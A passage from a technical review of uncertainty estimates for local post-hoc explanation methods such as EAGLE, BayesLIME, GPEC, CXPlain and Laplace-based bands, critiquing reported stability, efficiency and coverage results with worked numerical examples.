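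The earlier example of f(x) = x³, with the input at 0, shows how EAGLE's weight affects this. With one feature, the kernel width is 0.75, so after the seeds EAGLE chooses candidates very close to x = 0.75 and x = −0.75. The surrogate's slope is then about 0.56. Random sampling from a standard normal distribution, with the same weights, has a target slope of 0.66. EAGLE's slope is slightly closer to the actual slope at the input, which is 0.

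Without the weight, the rule would choose the most distant candidates, near x = 3 and x = −3. Their weight in the fit is about one ten-millionth, so those queries would be largely wasted and the ten seeds would determine the slope almost alone.

But EAGLE's result also looks much better than it is. A straight line with a slope of 0.5625 matches x³ exactly at 0.75 and −0.75, so the surrogate has almost no error on the points EAGLE chose. Repeated runs agree almost perfectly, and the credible interval is very narrow. None of this shows that the function is flat at the input. With more features, EAGLE spreads its queries over many directions, which will usually expose some of the misfit, so the effect should be weaker.

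### Agreement between runs

Chugh and colleagues compared nine methods on 50 inputs from each of six datasets. The models being explained were random forests for the four tabular datasets, including Magic, which contains simulated telescope signals. For the image datasets, they used a small convolutional network on MNIST, with each image divided into 20 superpixels, and VGG16 on ImageNet, with each image divided into 50. The scores are average Jaccard similarities between the top five features in repeated runs, so higher scores mean the runs agreed more.

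| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
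| US-LIME | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.587 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| DLIME | 0.409 | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.352 | – | – |

EAGLE has the highest score on four datasets and the second highest on the other two. Tilia, which uses a shallow decision tree as its surrogate, scores highest on COMPAS, but its lead of 0.032 is small compared with the variation between inputs. GLIME, which draws perturbations from a distribution concentrated near the input, clearly scores highest on ImageNet but does poorly on MNIST. Tilia's score and standard deviation on Magic are identical to LIME's, which may be a copying error.

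In this comparison, BayesLIME uses focused sampling but scores about the same as LIME on the tabular data and only slightly higher on the images. BayesLIME and EAGLE share a surrogate, so EAGLE's lead over BayesLIME must come from how they select perturbations. This is good evidence that EAGLE's selection rule makes explanations more repeatable. Some of the gain may occur because runs query nearly the same points and therefore agree, as in the x³ example.

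UnRAvEL's scores are surprisingly low. On MNIST, two sets of five superpixels drawn at random from 20 would have an average similarity of 0.155, slightly above UnRAvEL's 0.148. Adult is the only dataset shared with the stability test in *Select Wisely and Explain*, and the two Adult results nearly match only if the older table lists similarities instead of distances, as suspected earlier. The older test explained a support vector classifier with 100 queries per run, whereas Chugh and colleagues explained a random forest with 500. A longer run places more queries near the input, where a forest's output barely changes. But this can't explain the results on images, where the black boxes were neural networks.

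DLIME replaces random perturbations with clusters of training data so that every run gives the same explanation, which should give a similarity of 1. Its scores of 0.121 to 0.409 suggest that something else changed between runs, such as the data it clustered, or that the implementation was faulty. The comparison between EAGLE and BayesLIME is more trustworthy than the ranking of all nine methods.

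An earlier abstract on EAGLE also gives reason for some caution. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* tested expected information gain alongside Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which selects the perturbations for which plausible sets of coefficients give the most different predictions. The two rules are mathematically equivalent for this surrogate, because both maximise the mutual information between the coefficients and the next answer. Yet the reported relative input stability, where lower is better, was 1.68 for information gain and 0.84 for BALD. A twofold difference between equivalent rules can only come from chance or differences in the code.

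### Fewer queries for the same covariance

Chugh and colleagues also measured D-efficiency, (|V₀|/|Vₜ|)^(1/d), where V₀ is the prior value of V and Vₜ is its value after t queries. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. After 500 queries, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times BayesLIME's. These are largely the same result, because D-efficiency grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries.

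EAGLE chooses perturbations to shrink |V|, and D-efficiency measures how much |V| has shrunk. The test therefore confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't use the black box's predictions. It also doesn't check whether the weights are justified. A query with a weight of 0.9 adds three times as much to V⁻¹ as the same query with a weight of 0.3, even if the surrogate is no more accurate at that point.

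The supplement adds A-efficiency, which compares the sum of the coefficients' variances before and after the queries. EAGLE also scores best on this measure, but it is computed from the same matrix.

Chugh and colleagues report that D-efficiency rises as the ridge penalty gets stronger, but by their formula it should fall, because queries add less information when the prior is stronger. They may have compared every setting with the same fixed V₀, in which case a stronger penalty would raise the score even before any queries were made.

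A test of consistency between runs avoids this circularity. Chugh and colleagues combined agreement on the coefficients' signs and agreement on their ranking into one score. EAGLE first matched BayesLIME's 500-query score after 60 to 240 queries, depending on the dataset, which is 52% to 88% fewer. These figures probably overstate the reduction, because a score that fluctuates during a run can reach the required level early by chance and then fall below it again.

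### Running time

On COMPAS, Chugh and colleagues measured the following times per explanation with 500 queries.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.11 |
| EAGLE | 8.16 |
| BayesLIME | 14.56 |
| UnRAvEL | 102.29 |

EAGLE was also faster than BayesLIME on ImageNet, at 7.1 seconds compared with 34.7. Chugh and colleagues attribute its speed to a closed-form score that avoids computationally intensive optimisation. But BayesLIME's focused sampling also has a closed-form score, which requires the same matrix product, so the difference in speed probably comes from the code.

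EAGLE is unlikely to save time over random sampling when the black box is fast. At LIME's speed on COMPAS, a user could query more than 40,000 random perturbations in the time EAGLE takes for 500. If 500 EAGLE queries were as informative as 750 random ones, EAGLE would save time only when each black-box query takes more than about 32 milliseconds.

### Narrow intervals and coverage

Chugh and colleagues did not test the coverage of EAGLE's intervals in the paper or its supplement. The supplement plots 90% credible intervals for one applicant from German Credit and one person from Adult. EAGLE's intervals are narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME, and they interpret the narrower width as lower uncertainty. On the project page, they add that narrower intervals let practitioners separate important features from noise more confidently.

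Narrower intervals are useful only if they still contain their targets often enough. EAGLE chooses queries that make V small, and the width of each interval is proportional to √Vⱼⱼ, so we should expect narrow intervals whether or not the coefficients are accurate.

The prior in these experiments makes this a practical concern. Chugh and colleagues set its precision to d, so the ridge penalty for 20 features is 20, compared with 1 in the published BayesLIME. Suppose one of 20 superpixels has a target coefficient of 0.3 and the others have no effect. With 500 coin-flip perturbations, an average weight of 0.5 and s² = 0.02, the expected estimates and their 90% intervals are as follows.

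| Ridge penalty | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.267 to 0.324 |
| 20 | 0.231 | 0.206 to 0.256 |

The stronger penalty makes the interval 12% narrower and moves it well away from the target. It also makes explanations vary less between runs, so checking interval width and Jaccard similarity would not reveal the error.

A coverage test would compare EAGLE's intervals with a reference explanation from a very long run. If that run uses EAGLE, the test would show whether the intervals account for sampling error around EAGLE's own target. If it instead samples perturbations at random, with the same weights, the test would also capture any shift in the target caused by EAGLE's selection. Either reference should use a negligible ridge penalty, because a penalty that grows with the number of queries, or a run that is too short, would hide the shrinkage.

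## Uncertainty that the surrogate's intervals leave out

With enough perturbations, a BayesLIME interval narrows around the target coefficient, even if the linear surrogate fits badly. If the developer had trained the black box on another sample from the same population, the interval would have narrowed around a different number. BayLIME's and EAGLE's intervals have the same limitation, since they also describe the coefficients of one surrogate for one trained model. The intervals cover only sampling error out of the four sources of uncertainty listed at the start. A narrow interval also does not protect against a black box that behaves differently on perturbations than on real inputs.

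Several researchers have proposed measures of the uncertainty that the surrogate's intervals leave out. Each measure lets something other than the perturbations vary, so intervals with the same stated level can cover very different quantities.

### Explanations near a complicated decision boundary

In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) consider two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. If the classifier's decision boundary (the inputs where the predicted probability is one half) is jagged nearby, the most important feature can differ between the two patients. Their method, GPEC, assigns higher uncertainty to explanations near jagged parts of the boundary.

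UnRAvEL fits a Gaussian process to the black box's predictions, whereas GPEC fits one to the explanations. The user runs an explainer such as KernelSHAP on N inputs, and the process treats the importance of feature j as a function of the input. At a new input x, its variance is

$$v_j(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^{T}\left[K+\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_j^2)\right]^{-1}k(x).$$

K contains the similarities between the N inputs, k(x) contains those between x and each of them, and σⱼ² contains the explainer's own variance for feature j at each input. To compute a similarity, GPEC samples points m on the decision boundary and averages over pairs of them:

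$$k(x,x')=\sum_{m,m'}w_x(m)\,w_{x'}(m')\,e^{-\lambda d(m,m')},\qquad w_x(m)\propto e^{-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2}.$$

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for boundary points close to each input. The distance d is the length of the shortest path along the boundary. With λ = 1, the setting Hill and colleagues used, two points one unit apart on a straight boundary contribute 0.37. If the boundary winds and the path between them is three units long, they contribute only 0.05.

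Suppose the user has explained one other input, and the similarities are scaled so that k(x,x) = 1. A similarity of 0.9 between the two inputs reduces the variance at x from 1 to 0.19, but a similarity of 0.5 reduces it only to 0.75. An explanation therefore provides less information about nearby inputs where a complicated boundary lowers their similarity.

The σⱼ² term adds the explainer's own uncertainty. Hill and colleagues take it from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP or CXPlain (described below), or estimate it by repeating the run. In the example with a similarity of 0.9, σⱼ² = 0.1 raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.26. The relative size of the two sources of uncertainty depends on the units of the importances. A BayesLIME coefficient with a posterior standard deviation of 0.02 has σⱼ² = 0.0004, which makes almost no difference unless the user rescales the importances.

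Hill and colleagues prove that bending a piecewise linear boundary lowers k for every pair of inputs. This includes x paired with itself, so the prior variance k(x,x) also falls. Scaling k(x,x) to 1 avoids that problem, but the theorem then no longer determines whether the similarity between two inputs rises or falls.

GPEC holds the classifier and the explainer's settings fixed. It predicts the explanation at x from the explanations of other inputs, and its interval measures the uncertainty of that prediction. The user could run the explainer at x directly, so the interval is mainly useful as a warning against applying the explanation to similar cases. A jagged decision boundary doesn't make the explanation of x itself wrong.

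The variance formula also depends only on the inputs, the boundary and σⱼ², not on the importances, so for a deterministic explainer, where σⱼ² is zero, every feature gets the same uncertainty. GPEC's values can rank inputs by reliability, but they don't give a range for one feature's importance as a BayesLIME interval does.

Hill and colleagues compared GPEC with BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain on a synthetic classifier whose boundary, x₂ = 2cos(10/x₁), oscillates faster as x₁ approaches 0. GPEC's uncertainty estimates were highest for x₁ between −4 and 4, where the boundary is most complicated, while the other three methods gave nearly uniform estimates.

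They also trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, which makes a model simpler, and checked whether the average uncertainty fell. The table shows the fall from no regularisation to the strongest setting. For the two image datasets, they regularised the network by penalising its weights.

| Method | Census | Online Shoppers | German Credit | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
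| GPEC | 26% | 56% | 91% | 67% | 83% |
| BayesLIME | 2% | 5% | 47% | 70% | 74% |
| BayesSHAP | 0% | 0% | 5% | 68% | 77% |

CXPlain's values rose on four of the five datasets. GPEC responded much more strongly than BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on the tabular data, but about equally on the images. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising the networks made their explanations more stable in general. A smoother classifier is easier to fit with a linear surrogate, which lowers s and narrows the intervals. BayesLIME's intervals therefore depend on the classifier's complexity as well as the number of perturbations. The test shows which measures respond to a simpler model, but not whether the explanations with high uncertainty were wrong.

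Once trained, GPEC took 0.11 seconds to produce 100 uncertainty estimates on the Census data, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME. GPEC works only for classifiers, and its accuracy depends on how well the user can sample the decision boundary.

### Resampling the explainer and calibrating the prediction

In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) train a second neural network to explain the black box. For each training example, they mask one feature at a time, record how much the black box's error rises, and scale the increases to add up to 1. The second network learns to predict these shares from the input alone. To get intervals, they use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new training set at random with replacement and training another explainer on it. They report the median across explainers as the importance and use quantiles as the ends of the interval.

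Only the explainer's training data vary and the black box stays fixed, so the interval measures how much the learned explainer depends on its training sample. For an input with p features and a known label, the user could compute the shares exactly with p + 1 queries and would need neither the explainer nor the interval. Schwab and Karlen report that the widths correlate strongly with the explainer's accuracy on new data. The widths are therefore useful for ranking explanations, but if all the explainers make the same mistake, the interval will be narrow and wrong.

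*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes and speeds up Calibrated Explanations, a method that starts by assessing how reliable the prediction is. The user sets aside labelled examples and fits a curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities matching the observed frequencies. The method fits this curve twice, adding the input being explained once with label 0 and once with label 1. The two fits give the probabilities p_low and p_high, which form an interval. The point estimate is p_high/(1 − p_low + p_high), so an interval from 0.70 to 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.73. Each feature also gets a weight with its own interval.

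Here, the unknown label of one input varies while the trained model stays fixed. The documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *calibrated-explanations* links the intervals to a lack of knowledge caused by limited training or calibration data. However, the method never retrains the model, so their width doesn't directly measure how a new training set would change the explanation. The guarantee applies to the prediction. One of the two labels must be correct, so one of the two probabilities comes from a curve fitted with the correct label. A feature's weight doesn't automatically have the same guarantee.

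### Other training data

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, let the black box itself vary. They distinguish auditing a trained model from scientific inquiry, where the user wants to learn about the process that generated the data. For inquiry, the target is the explanation of the optimal model, the one with the lowest expected loss on the whole population. If the class of models includes the true process, the optimal model is that process.

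A linear example from Marx and colleagues shows how far a trained model's explanation can be from this target. The outcome equals the first of three features plus noise with a variance of 1, but the first two features have a correlation of 0.99. When they refitted a linear model to 100 subsamples of the data, the fits consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature.

The data determine the sum of the first two coefficients well, but provide little information about how to divide it between them. With 100 training examples and a ridge penalty of 1, the average fit has coefficients of about 0.75 and 0.25, although the true values are 1 and 0. Refitting to subsamples doesn't reveal this error, because the penalty pulls every fit in the same direction.

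Marx and colleagues propose three intervals that are meant to contain the optimal model's explanation:

- The frequentist interval considers every model whose training loss is close enough to the lowest achievable loss. Learning theory determines how close, so that the set contains the optimal model with, say, 95% probability. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest importance in the set. Finding those extremes exactly is hard for complicated models, and an incomplete search makes the interval too narrow.
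- The Bayesian interval uses a posterior over models. The user draws models from it, explains each one and takes quantiles of the results. Its guarantee requires draws from the exact posterior, which are rarely available for neural networks.
- The conformal interval requires only a prior. The user draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate new labels for the real inputs, trains a model on those labels and records the gap between the two models' explanations. After many rounds, the user takes a gap that about 95% of rounds don't exceed and extends the interval that far on either side of the real model's explanation.

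The coverage test used 100 sets of true coefficients drawn from a standard normal prior, with 100 training examples generated for each set using the same correlated features. The explanation was a Shapley-based importance, and the intended coverage was 95%.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted models | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
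| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The frequentist interval needs no prior, but it is about four times as wide as the other two because its guarantee must hold in the worst case. The Bayesian and conformal results depend on the prior being right. When the true coefficients were centred on 1 instead of 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1%. Conformal coverage rose to 98.7%, although a different wrong prior could have lowered it.

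These methods need the training data or the ability to retrain, so a user who can only query the black box can't use them. In Marx and colleagues' experiments with MNIST digits, the uncertainty became negligible with 10,000 training examples. On a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide for any useful conclusion about which features mattered most. They also caution that even an explanation of the true process doesn't generally show what causes what.

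### A posterior over the network's weights

For a neural network already in use, an option that takes less computation is to approximate the posterior over its weights. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) does this for a network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in a voltage waveform, such as sags (short drops in voltage). A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that is centred on the trained weights and is narrower in directions where the training loss rises more steeply.

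Chen and colleagues draw 100 networks from this distribution and explain each by occlusion. They set a one-cycle window of the waveform to zero, record how much the predicted probability falls, then slide the window along and repeat. This involves no surrogate and no random perturbations, so the maps have no sampling error and differ only because the networks' weights differ. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the maps at each moment form a band.

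They describe this band as having distribution-free coverage, but that coverage is for the map of one more network drawn from the same distribution. With 100 draws, a new draw falls between the 5th and 95th values with probability 90/101, or about 89%. This holds for any continuous distribution over networks, even one that approximates the posterior poorly, so it doesn't show that the band contains the map of a retrained network or of the true process.

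The width of the band also depends heavily on tuning. The precision of the weights (the inverse of their covariance) is sF + λI, where F measures the curvature of the training loss. In the textbook formula, s is 1 when F is summed over the training data. Chen and colleagues instead chose s = 10¹¹ and λ = 10⁵, so that the sampled networks matched the trained one in accuracy and confidence. That value of λ alone limits the standard deviation of every weight to about 0.003.

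This keeps the samples close to the trained network, which could explain why the 5th-percentile map placed more of its relevance inside the disturbance (69.1%) than the original network's map (67.1%) or an ensemble of five separately trained networks (at most 64.2%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members rely on different parts of the signal, which blurs the combined map. The Laplace band leaves out that disagreement, which is the uncertainty to measure for someone who wants to know what retraining would change.

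The band responded to some changes in the input, and its average width rose from 0.111 on synthetic waveforms to 0.200 on field recordings. A randomly chosen field recording had a wider band than a randomly chosen synthetic waveform about 73% of the time, while its prediction entropy was higher only 61% of the time. For detecting waveforms with an unusual frequency, band width was close to chance and entropy worked better. Under heavy noise, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 12.4%, but the band widened by only about a third, from 0.117 to 0.155. A moderately narrow band therefore does not guarantee that the classifier is working.

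*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) generalises the approach to any distribution over models and any suitable explanation method, including random ones. It distinguishes the error caused by drawing finitely many models from the error caused by using the wrong distribution over models. Drawing more models reduces only the first error, just as using more perturbations reduces sampling error but not misfit.

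Because the framework allows random explanation methods, a user could also run BayesLIME on every sampled network. The variance of a fitted coefficient φ̂ⱼ would then be

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j\mid f)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_j\mid f]\big).$$

The first term is the average sampling variance for one network, which BayesLIME is designed to estimate. The second is the variation between networks, which remains however many perturbations are sampled.

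### A narrow interval and a wide one for the same feature

Marx and colleagues' linear example can show both kinds of interval. In this calculation, which is not from their paper, a trained model has the average coefficients, 0.75 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. A user explains one of its predictions with BayesLIME, using 1,000 equally weighted perturbations drawn independently from a standard normal distribution around the input and measuring each prediction relative to the one at the input. The black box is linear, so the surrogate can fit it exactly.

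| Question about the first feature's coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| What is it in this trained model? | 0.748 to 0.751 |
| What would it be after retraining on 100 new examples? | 0.05 to 1.45 |
| What is it in the process that generated the data? | −0.24 to 1.73 |

The BayesLIME interval, in the top row, contains the trained model's coefficient of 0.75. The retraining interval is nearly 500 times as wide and is also correct, because 95% of models trained on new samples of this size would have a coefficient in that range. The Bayesian interval with the correct prior, in the bottom row, contains the true value of 1.

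A developer checking how the deployed model uses the first feature needs the narrow interval. A scientist who read it as a range for the feature's real effect would rule out the true value. Another 9,000 perturbations would narrow the BayesLIME interval to about ±0.0002 and leave the other two unchanged. Training on 10,000 examples instead of 100 would narrow the interval for the true coefficient from ±0.98 to about ±0.14.
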